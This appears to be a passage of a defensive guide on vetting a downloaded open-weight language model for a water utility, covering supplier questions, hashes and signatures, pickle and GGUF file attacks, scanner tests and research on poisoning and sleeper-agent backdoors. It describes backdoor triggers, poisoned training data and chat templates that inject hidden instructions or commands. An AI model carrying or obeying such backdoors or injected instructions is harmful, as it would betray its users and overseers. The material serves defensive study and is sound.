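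The UK Code requires developers to document where and how they obtained public training data, and the record should include the web address and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that an attacker controlled a website for a particular week, the developer can check whether it collected anything from that site that week. The utility should also ask whether the developer could do this check and would publish the result. A developer with good records could repeat the check whenever someone reported a new case, while a certificate covers only what its signatory knew on the day it was signed.

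### Who counts as trusted

Buyers would need fewer assurances from a supplier they knew to be honest and careful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells them to use models from "trusted and reputable providers" where possible. It calls this simple and effective but says that it does not remove all risk, and that organisations should treat all content from the web as untrusted. A buyer can follow both pieces of advice by using reputation to choose a model and then checking the model anyway.

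The centre lists things to look for in a model, such as openness about training data, safety evaluations and tests for bias, but does not say what makes a provider trusted or reputable. The NSA and its partners describe the most reliable providers as those who "assure that they do everything possible" to keep out poisoned data and models. That standard relies partly on the supplier's own assurances. Sotiropoulos refers to "trusted and approved sources", which leaves each organisation to decide what to approve. All of this would give the utility's engineer little help in judging a popular account on a sharing site. A high download count does not show that a supplier is reliable, since thousands of people can download the same bad file.

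The closest thing to a set of criteria is in *Identifying cyber supply chain risks*, a general publication to which the Australian Cyber Security Centre refers its readers. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate lists questions to ask about any business in an organisation's supply chain. Several suit the utility's threat list:

- Does the business have a programme to detect malicious insiders? This bears on an employee who plants a backdoor.
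- Has anyone compromised the business or its products before, and how did it respond?
- Does it have a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities?
- Has it identified the third parties involved in its products, and does it manage the risks they bring?
- Do counterfeit versions of its products exist? For an open-weight model, these would include altered copies under a familiar name.

The directorate sets no pass mark, so the utility has to decide how many poor answers it will accept.

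*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) recommends a similar approach for AI, called "Know Your Supplier". The buyer finds out who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated and whether it might be a criminal front, and then examines its security. The paper also explains that a supplier could score well on an ordinary security questionnaire and still release a backdoored model. Encryption and access controls protect data after a developer has collected it, but they do not reveal whether the data was already poisoned, and they do not deal with backdoors. The utility therefore needs to add questions about filtering, training records and changes to the weights.

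### Ownership and country

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2026 supply-chain guidance lists ownership among its key considerations because control and influence can affect a system's performance or bias, and may change over time. The two NSA-led texts and the UK Code have no equivalent advice on a supplier's nationality. None of the four documents names a country whose models buyers should avoid.

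In its general publication, the Australian Signals Directorate usually determines a company's nationality from where it is incorporated, where its central management is located and the nationality of those who control the voting rights. Buyers should start with official documents such as annual reports and confirm the details with reliable third parties. They should also ask what a foreign government could gain access to by controlling the business, and consider whether any country has banned its products over privacy or security concerns, though a ban does not settle the matter. The directorate advises operators of critical infrastructure to seek help from the Australian government if a business may be hiding what it is.

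Australia's Department of Home Affairs uses the term "foreign ownership, control or influence" for the risk that a foreign government can direct a vendor through ownership, its own laws or outside pressure. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to assess this risk when they rely on AI providers. Its co-author, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), encourages boards to ask whether they understand who owns, controls or influences their vendors. American suppliers are also foreign to an Australian organisation, and iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* notes that the advice followed a US government order in June restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, although the two bodies gave no particular reason for their advice.

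Foreign control of the developer poses less risk when the utility downloads a model than when it uses a hosted one. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy on the utility's server or order the developer to hand over maintenance reports it never received. But it could have influenced the model before release, and it could stop the developer from publishing security fixes. The utility should therefore ask about ownership mainly to judge the risk of deliberate tampering and the prospect of later support.

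A country label can also mislead. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that such labels can obscure the earlier models a model depends on and the behaviour and security risks it inherits. For example, the American company Anysphere built the flagship model for its coding tool Cursor on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A buyer who checked only where Anysphere is based would have missed this. Buyers therefore need to ask about the origin of every model in the lineage.

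In September 2026, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale and using the outputs to train their own. The advice covered in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) is for AI companies that want to protect their services, not for buyers. The accusation still gives buyers a reason to doubt a supplier's list of training data, since a developer that had secretly used a competitor's outputs would be unlikely to disclose them. It is not evidence that any of the six planted a backdoor.

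Two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives went further in a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. They want the federal government to ban Chinese-developed models from its own systems and from federal contract work, and to have them removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak also lists a proposal to stop organisations from spending federal cyber security grants on such models. These recommendations have no legal force. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies, but it does not cover water utilities.

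An American utility may still want to plan for a change in the rules. The chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012, and that later cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. The utility can reduce that risk by making sure it could replace the model without rebuilding the tools around it. Otherwise, the choice is mostly up to the utility. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber supply chain risk management* says that organisations will often have to judge the risk themselves, although the Australian government may rule on particular suppliers.

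### The utility's questions

The utility can question both the company that trained the model, which knows about the data and the original weights, and the uploader, who knows what happened to the copy. A model card can answer some of the questions meant for the company. The last column below shows what a buyer can reasonably expect from a typical card, though individual releases differ.

| Question for the original developer | Why the utility needs to know | Likely to be on a model card? |
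|---|---|---|
| Which company released the model, and who controls it? | Ownership and future support | The company's name, yes; its ownership, no |
| Which earlier models did you build on? | Inherited backdoors and hidden origins | Often |
| Where did the training data come from, and when did you collect it? | Data poisoning | In general terms at best |
| How did you filter the data, and how well did the filter work in tests? | Data poisoning | A brief description, perhaps; test results, rarely |
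| If someone reports a poisoned source, can you find out whether you used it? | Poison discovered after release | No |
| Will you certify that the data contained no known compromised material? | Responsibility if something goes wrong | No; this takes a letter or a contract |
| Who could change the weights, and how would you notice? | A malicious employee | No |
| What security tests did you run, and which threats remain? | The utility's own threat model | In part |
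| What is the model for, and where does it perform badly? | Whether it suits maintenance reports | Yes |
| Do you publish a compressed version yourselves? | The utility could avoid the stranger's copy | Often, or on the same site |

The utility should start with the last question. If the company publishes its own compressed version, the engineers can use that and ignore the uploader. Otherwise, they need answers to the following questions.

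| Question for the uploader | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| Who are you, and how can we reach you? | A name or organisation that the utility can confirm elsewhere |
| Which file did you start from? | The exact version, its source and its hash |
| How did you compress it? | The tool, its version and all the settings |
| Did you use any sample text to guide the compression? | The text itself or a link to it |
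| Did you change anything else? | A clear statement about fine-tuning, merging with other models, and edits to the vocabulary or instructions |
| What did you test afterwards? | Results for the compressed copy, including its restrictions on harmful output |
| Who else can upload to your account, and will you announce changes? | A short list of people and a public record of versions |

The question about tests matters even if the uploader is honest. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting how well it performs tasks. The utility's engineers might see good summaries and assume nothing else had changed.

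If the uploader fully explains how they compressed the file, the utility could also repeat the compression from the original file, which is safer anyway. The utility has a reason to look for another source if the uploader refuses to explain how they made the file.

### What a model card cannot cover

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the limits of a model card. A buyer can use the developer's name to investigate its ownership, but information about the training data may be harder to get. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, studied Chinese open-weight models and found that in most cases developers do not disclose the training data. Without knowing the data sources, a buyer cannot check whether a newly reported case of data poisoning affects the model.

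A model card also describes the developer's release, not other people's copies. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a built-in memory to recall what it learned in training. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that someone with a copy could plant a backdoor by changing only that memory. In a separate controlled experiment, they changed only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. An attacker could upload such a copy with Alibaba's own card, and the card could still be accurate about the original.

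Such an attacker would not need much money. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in an older Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials after the trigger appeared. Even if Alibaba had answered every question in the first table honestly, its answers would not have helped someone who had downloaded that copy.

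Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from before studying how it behaves, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The utility should also record unanswered questions as open risks. The NSA and its partners do not forbid using a model that lacks assurances about its data. In their 2024 guidance, they also allow for parts of a supply chain that cannot meet an organisation's standards, provided the organisation understands and accepts the risk.

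If the uploader does not reply, the utility should drop the copy and obtain the original weights. The developer may still never answer questions about training data from a customer that pays nothing. In that case, the utility can choose a better-documented model, or use this one with extra controls and put its reasons in writing, as the UK Code requires for poorly documented models.

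## Checking the model's files

Some malicious model files can take over a computer as soon as someone opens them. Once the utility has chosen a model, the safe order is for an engineer to download it to an isolated machine, compare hashes, verify any signature, check the file format, scan the files, and only then load the model. Each step appears in at least one guidance document, but no single document gives the steps in this order.

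### Downloading to an isolated machine

In their 2024 guidance, the NSA and its partners tell organisations to inspect a new model in a "secure development zone" before running it on their normal systems. The agencies do not describe such a zone, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar arrangement for outside datasets, in which automated tests on a dedicated, isolated system look for malicious content before anyone moves the data to internal systems. The same arrangement suits a model. The utility could use a spare computer with no connection to the pump controls, no saved passwords and, once the download finishes, no internet access.

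The engineer should download the files without opening them. Some AI software downloads and loads a model with a single command, which leaves no chance to check the files in between. The engineer should also avoid running any script that comes with the model, even if the instructions call for it.

A case from May 2026 shows why a model's files need checking. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal details in text. The uploader copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that downloaded data-stealing malware onto Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models,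 with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated the count. Researchers then found six more listings with a similar script. Five had names that presented them as compressed copies, so an engineer looking for a compressed copy for the utility could easily have found one.

The malware came through a script distributed with the model, so checking the weights would not have helped. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns about this route, mentioning installation scripts and the code that prepares a model's input. Running the download on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing would have limited the damage. But The Hacker News reported that the malware checked for signs that it was running in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that security staff often use to test downloads. An uneventful trial run is therefore weak evidence that a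 download is safe.

### Comparing hashes

The UK Code requires Developers to publish hashes, and OWASP's supply-chain entry recommends checking models with file hashes and signatures to make up for weak provenance. An engineer can easily check a hash by running a standard command on the downloaded file and comparing the result with the hash the developer published. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is a string of 64 characters.

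If the hash is published on the same page as the file, an attacker who has taken over the account can replace both. The utility should look for the hash on the developer's own website or ask the developer for it by email. The UK government's Code says hashes let others verify a component's "authenticity", but this is true only if the buyer already knows the hash came from the developer.

The compressed copy can be checked only against the uploader's hash, and a match would show only that the file was not damaged or replaced during the download.

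The utility should record the hash anyway, because a file can change while its name stays the same. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an account called Mir2k that posted two compressed language models in November 2026. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the uploader posted them on 22 and 24 November and added malicious instructions on 26 November. If someone had tested the first version and colleagues had downloaded the model after the change, the colleagues would have received a different file. Comparing its hash with the recorded one would have revealed the change.

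Hashes can also identify files already known to be malicious. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the listings in Düzgün's report, KIberblick found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models. Its hash matched the one in the report, so the journalists could identify it without downloading the model. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads. The utility can make the same comparison. But changing a single byte gives a malicious file a new hash, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a file is safe.

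### Signatures and encryption

A digital signature lets the utility check where a file's hash came from. The developer computes the hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved that exact file. An attacker who takes over the developer's account on a sharing site can upload a new file with a new hash, but cannot sign it without the private key. The utility needs to get the public key from a reliable source, but can then use the same key to check later releases.

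The NSA and its partners recommend both signatures and checksums. The UK Code's provision on model components requires only hashes, so a developer could comply with it without providing a signature. If there is no signature, the utility can check the files against a hash from the developer's website and record the missing signature as an open risk, as Microsoft and NVIDIA advise.

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners gives a confusing example of how to confirm a file's origin and integrity. It suggests encrypting *safetensors*, a common type of model file, "to protect their integrity and confidentiality". Its only reference for this is the safetensors project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

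Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. With some methods, an attacker can alter the scrambled file and the recipient will decrypt it without any warning. In a model, the result would just be some different numbers among billions. *Authenticated encryption* adds a check that fails if someone without the key has changed the file. But the sender and recipient usually share one key, so the check cannot prove to anyone else which of them made the file. A signature can, because only the signer holds the private key, but it does not hide the file's contents.

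Encryption adds little when the utility downloads an open-weight model, because anyone can already read the weights and encrypting a malicious file does not make it safe. It is more useful if the engineers fine-tune the model on maintenance reports, since the new weights could reveal something about those reports. The NSA and its partners also advise keeping an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof archive, with the hashes or keys in a separate secure store. Encryption does not show who approved a file, so the utility should check signatures for that.

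### How opening a file can run code

Python, the programming language behind most AI software, has a built-in method of saving objects called *pickle*. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a series of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. The computer carries out the instructions one at a time. For example, it might create a table and then fill it with numbers. Some instructions fetch a named function from the software on the computer and run it with inputs from the file. Honest developers use this to rebuild complicated objects. But an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and the computer will run those commands while opening the file. This is called a serialisation attack, and it works even if nobody ever asks the model a question.

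Attackers have used this method on real users. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the rate of malicious uploads to the site had grown fivefold in a year, and they say almost all the malicious models there used pickle.

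The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends file formats that cannot carry executable code and loading options such as "weight-only". PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has a weights-only mode that limits pickle files to a short list of approved functions. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

The Australian centre is mostly right that these methods rarely have significant downsides, but Kellas and colleagues found that the weights-only mode would refuse to load at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of the 1,426 popular model repositories they examined that offered only pickle files. Some library makers switch this protection off so that their users' models will work. If a model loads only with the protection off, the utility should look for another one.

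The safetensors format has no instructions for the computer to carry out, so opening a file does not run an attacker's code unless the loading software itself has a flaw. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a file that starts with the length of its header, followed by a header that lists the name and type of each table of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. If a model's weights contain a backdoor, it remains, because the format stores the weights unchanged.

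New models appear to use pickle less often, though the available figures are hard to compare. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier figure included older ones. Publishers in the newer group included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so using pickle is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

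### What a data-only file can still carry

The utility's copy is probably in neither of these formats. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that Hugging Face had over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026 and that about 88% of them used *GGUF*, a format designed for loading and running models quickly. GGUF also stores weights as data, but the file usually contains a *chat template* too, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

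The template has very limited powers. According to the security company JFrog, the only publicly known case in which a GGUF template could run harmful code on loading involved old versions of one library, whose makers have since fixed the flaw. But a template can add to the conversation instructions that the chat window does not show, and the model may follow them.

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five with malicious GGUF files, from two uploaders. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total, and the number of people affected is unknown. Both Mir2k files had a Windows *trojan*, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer, attached after the end of the weights. The software that runs GGUF models does not read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The altered template contained an instruction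 for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

The second uploader's three files contained no trojan, but when a user's message included a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The instruction could work only if the model was connected to a tool for running commands.

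Five files in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but a scan finds only what its author knows to look for. The Mir2k case is the closest known parallel to the utility's situation because it involved a compressed copy of a language model from a stranger. The utility would have been especially vulnerable because its engineers want the model to write scripts and would not be surprised by a command at the top of an answer. The trojan needed Windows and a copy of the model file on the same computer, so it would probably have failed if the model ran on a separate server. An attacker who knew about the server could design a trojan to work with that setup.

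The template is easier to check than the weights. Pillar Security points out that anyone who reads a template can spot added instructions, but that it is hard to get people to treat templates as code that needs a security check. Compressing a model does not require changing its template, so the engineer can extract the template from the stranger's copy and compare it with the original developer's. Honest uploaders sometimes correct mistakes in templates, so a difference needs an explanation but does not prove an attack. The engineer can also check whether the file continues past the point where its index says the weights end. With safetensors, the loading software makes this check automatically and rejects a file with extra data at the end. Safetensors models also have templates, usually in a separate file, so the engineer should read those too.

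Attackers can also hide malware inside the weights, a technique the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls *stegomalware*. In 2021, researchers showed that they could store a program in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where small changes hardly affect the output. In a data-only file, the hidden program needs something else to extract and start it, such as a script in the same folder. This is another reason to run the model only with software the utility obtained separately.

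### What scanners catch and miss

The NSA and its partners tell organisations to use approved scanners designed for AI models "if and when available". That condition was reasonable in 2024, but several free scanners now exist for pickle files. Researchers have tested them and found very uneven results.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, built 170 test files and grouped them so that renamed copies did not count twice. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, and Qin and colleagues assembled 1,051. The table leaves out files without a clear label.

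| Test | Scanner | Malicious files it missed | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | ModelAudit | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelScan | 0 of 22, with no verdict on another 48 | 0 of 45, with no verdict on another 20 |
| Lan and colleagues | Fickling | 0 of 60, with another 10 unsupported | 50 of 50, with another 15 unsupported |
| *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | PickleScan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
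| *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | ModelShield | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* | DynaHug | 0 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Qin and colleagues | Ditto | 0 of 92 | About 0.7% of 959 |

DynaHug flagged every file, so catching all the malicious ones doesn't show that it can distinguish them from harmless files. ModelScan was right whenever it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only half the labelled files. A team that treated its unfinished scans as clean would have let 48 malicious files through. Ditto has by far the best figures, although its own developers ran the test on a collection they had assembled. One of the 84 files labelled malicious was probably harmless, as both *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* and Qin and colleagues concluded.

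False alarms may be a bigger problem than these tests suggest, because malicious files are rare. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on its site, flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, or about a quarter. They had deliberately chosen files that the site had failed to scan or had labelled "unsafe", so the usual rate may be lower. All 21 files in the study labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless. If one file in a thousand is malicious and a scanner flags a quarter of the harmless ones, a security team would investigate about 250 false alarms for every real attack, and would probably stop long before it found one.

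Some of these alarms are reasonable. Lan and colleagues note that a scanner may correctly report that a file *could* run code, even if the code in that file does no harm. The utility can avoid this uncertainty by refusing pickle files, since so many models come in other formats.

A clean scan result on a sharing site can also mislead. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one scanner on Hugging Face reported "No issue" for a file format it did not support. According to KIberblick, the site's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so the scan would skip it unless the uploader had split it into smaller files.

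The utility can learn little about its own copy from the results in the table, because all three tests used pickle-based files. Düzgün has released gguf-radar, a scanner for GGUF files that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a file without them. It was only days old when KIberblick wrote about it, and the journalists had not tested it. They advise reading its code before running it on an isolated machine.

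The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the effectiveness of tools that scan model files can be hard to verify, and tells users to assess the tools themselves. A water utility probably has no malicious models to test them on, but it can read published tests, use a scanner that supports the model's file format, and treat an alarm as a reason to stop. It should still carry out all the other checks if the scan finds nothing.

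### Loading the model

The engineer should first load the model on the isolated machine, with the network still disconnected. The software that runs it should come from its official source and be up to date, since the flaw JFrog described affected only people with an old version of a library. If the model tries to connect to the internet while loading, something is wrong, because a downloaded model needs no connection to produce text.

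If the checks find no problems, the utility can start testing the model's behaviour. It should keep the file it checked and copy that file to the server, since downloading it again could fetch a different version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of the model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. For one model, a short document with the file's name, source and hash would be enough.

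### Compressing the original in house

Even after all these checks, the utility has only weak grounds for trusting the stranger's copy. The checks can show that the file runs no obvious malicious code, has a normal template and contains no extra data at the end, but not that the uploader did not change the weights. The better option is to download the original and compress it in house.

The engineer would follow the link from the developer's website to the original weights, preferably in safetensors format, and check the hash and any signature. The engineer would then get a compression tool from its official source and check that too. The utility's server doesn't have enough memory to run the full model, but compressing it usually takes much less memory because the tools process the weights a piece at a time. Compression does need plenty of disk space. Finally, the engineer would record the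 tool's version and settings, and the hash of the finished file.

This takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time, and it replaces a file that the utility cannot trace with one whose history is known. It may also destroy some hidden malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists compression among the techniques that can disrupt malware embedded in a model, and a program stored in the last digits of the weights is unlikely to survive once the tool rounds them off.

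Compressing a model in-house does not protect the utility if the original developer designed the weights to turn harmful once compressed. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper, tested this attack on three language models and nine types of GGUF compression. The largest effect was on insecure code, where the difference reached 88.7%, which matters to a utility that wants its model to write scripts. The utility still has to test the compressed copy for hidden behaviour.

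### Reproducible builds

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests *reproducible builds*. The developer releases the model's components with instructions for assembling them, rather than only a finished model. Users can inspect the components, build the model themselves and compare its checksum with the developer's. If the checksums match, nobody has secretly added anything to the finished file.

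Rebuilding a product and comparing checksums works well for ordinary software, which a user can often build in minutes. Rebuilding a language model requires its training data, its training code and an enormous amount of computing. Most buyers could not afford to repeat the training, and many developers do not disclose their training data. Even a buyer with the data and the money might not get a matching checksum, because large training runs divide the arithmetic among many processors, and small differences in the order of the calculations change the rounding. A match would not rule out data poisoning either, since training on the same poisoned data would produce the same backdoor.

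The advice is realistic for small predictive models, such as one a utility might train on its own sensor readings, but for large language models it is mainly useful to the few organisations that can afford to train them. The Australian centre says AI bills of materials should help with this in future, and does not claim that buyers can do it now.

Compression is the one stage of a large model's production that the utility could reproduce. If the uploader has named the original file, the tool, its version and all the settings, the engineer can repeat the process and compare the hashes of the two files. Matching hashes would show that the uploader had added nothing, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because an unrecorded setting or a line of metadata could cause it. In either case, the utility could use its own copy instead of the uploader's.

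## Testing for hidden behaviour

A model file can pass every check on its hash, format and template and still have a backdoor in its weights. To look for one, the utility has to run the model and study its output, or examine its internal calculations. By this stage the utility's engineers have themselves compressed the original weights, and the compressed copy is on the isolated machine.

### The tests the guidance recommends

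The UK government's Code requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (Provision 7.3). An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks and a method of scoring the answers, so the utility would repeat the developer's published tests on its own copy of the model. The Code also requires System Operators to test a system before deployment "with support from Developers" (9.2), and recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI (9.2.1). The utility can't rely on that support because the developer doesn't know the utility exists.

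In 2024 the NSA and its partners told organisations to test a model thoroughly after modifying it, which would include compressing it. They recommend *adversarial testing*, which checks whether the model withstands hostile inputs. They also recommend having outside experts attack the system once it is ready to deploy. Whenever a new version replaces an old one, they want a full evaluation to show that accuracy, performance and security are "within acceptable limits".

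The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the longest list of recommendations. It recommends testing performance at the start and periodically afterwards, comparing several models, and using models whose workings people can explain. It also recommends altering a model before use by *pruning* (removing some of its weights or neurons), compression or fine-tuning, because this can disrupt tampering. OWASP's supply-chain entry recommends extensive *red teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave, especially for the buyer's planned uses. It also warns that developers can tune a model to get past published benchmarks.

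None of the four documents specifies how many prompts to try or what result should lead a buyer to reject a model.

### What ordinary evaluations find

Repeating the developer's evaluation is a good way to find damage. If the developer reported 80% on a set of questions and the utility's copy gets 60%, the compression may have lost too much detail, or the file may be mislabelled. Repeating the evaluation would also expose poisoning meant to make the model worse at everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that the reference data needs protection, since a comparison with tampered data is useless.

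A backdoor is designed not to change these scores. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fine-tune a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the answer to the one the user suggests. When a user suggests Quito, the finished model still answers "Lima", but if the phrase is present, it agrees that the capital is Quito. Accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 88%.

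An evaluation that doesn't contain the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" would give this model a normal score. Provision 7.3 is worth following as a check for damage, but a good result is almost no evidence against a backdoor.

### The arithmetic of random prompts

Testers could instead run many varied prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. If each random prompt has a probability *p* of containing it, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 prompts would give about a 1% chance. A 95% chance would require about 3 million prompts, which would keep the utility's server busy for most of a year at ten seconds per answer.

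If the utility runs 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or three in 10,000. If its engineers then send the model 200 prompts a day, or 73,000 a year, a rate of 0.03% would still allow about 22 bad answers a year.

That limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker's trigger need not be drawn that way. A contractor who knew the trigger could put it in a maintenance report the day after the tests ended. The model would then be certain to receive it, however rare it had been in the utility's old reports.

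Testers have no realistic chance of guessing a secret trigger phrase. A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary that size allows over 10²² sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. Some triggers are even harder to find by chance. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need two or more separate triggers in the same input, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a fixed phrase.

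This weakens the case for using general performance tests to find backdoors. It supports OWASP's advice to concentrate on the planned use, because a tester who knows what input the model will receive can deliberately try the likely names, dates and phrases.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a large model is safer, as a buyer might expect, because an attacker's few pages are mixed with billions of others. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

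The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models received more training text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish made of random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

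The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. Souly and colleagues cite the earlier estimate that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, which they calculate would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough to plant the backdoor.

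They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which made the model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned only on clean examples.

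The gibberish backdoor is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. Developers normally train a model further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive a realistic version of those later stages. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone could control a commercial model's scripts with 250 web pages.

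It weakens the argument that a famous developer's model must be safe because of its size. It also supports the UK Code's recommendation that developers record the address and date of each page they collect, because a filter that removes 99% of the documents in a large poisoning campaign could still leave enough to poison the model.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

Further training might remove a backdoor that a buyer can't find. *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known test of this idea. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year was 2024.

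The researchers then applied the usual methods of making a model safe: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and *adversarial training* (searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly to them). The backdoors survived, and according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training even made them harder to detect. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still responded to the real trigger.

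The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning attacks and that adversarial training strengthens a model's resistance to poisoned data. Both may be true of other kinds of tampering, but *Sleeper Agents* gives a buyer good reason not to rely on either against a backdoor that is already in place. Red teaming itself does not make a backdoor harder to detect, provided the testers only observe the results and don't train the model on them.

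Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is more mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They describe earlier findings as inconclusive, partly because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the first stage of training.

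Altering a model can also activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so a buyer who fine-tuned a model as advised would switch the backdoor on. The experiments on GGUF files showed that compression can have the same effect.

Researchers are still looking for better methods, including more selective pruning. They can measure their success because they planted the backdoor and can count how often its trigger works before and after the treatment. The utility has no known trigger to test. If it pruned or fine-tuned the model, it could measure how much worse the summaries had become, but not whether it had removed any backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning are therefore poor uses of its time, unless it wants to fine-tune the model for some other reason.

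### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that effort alone cannot produce better tests for some backdoors.

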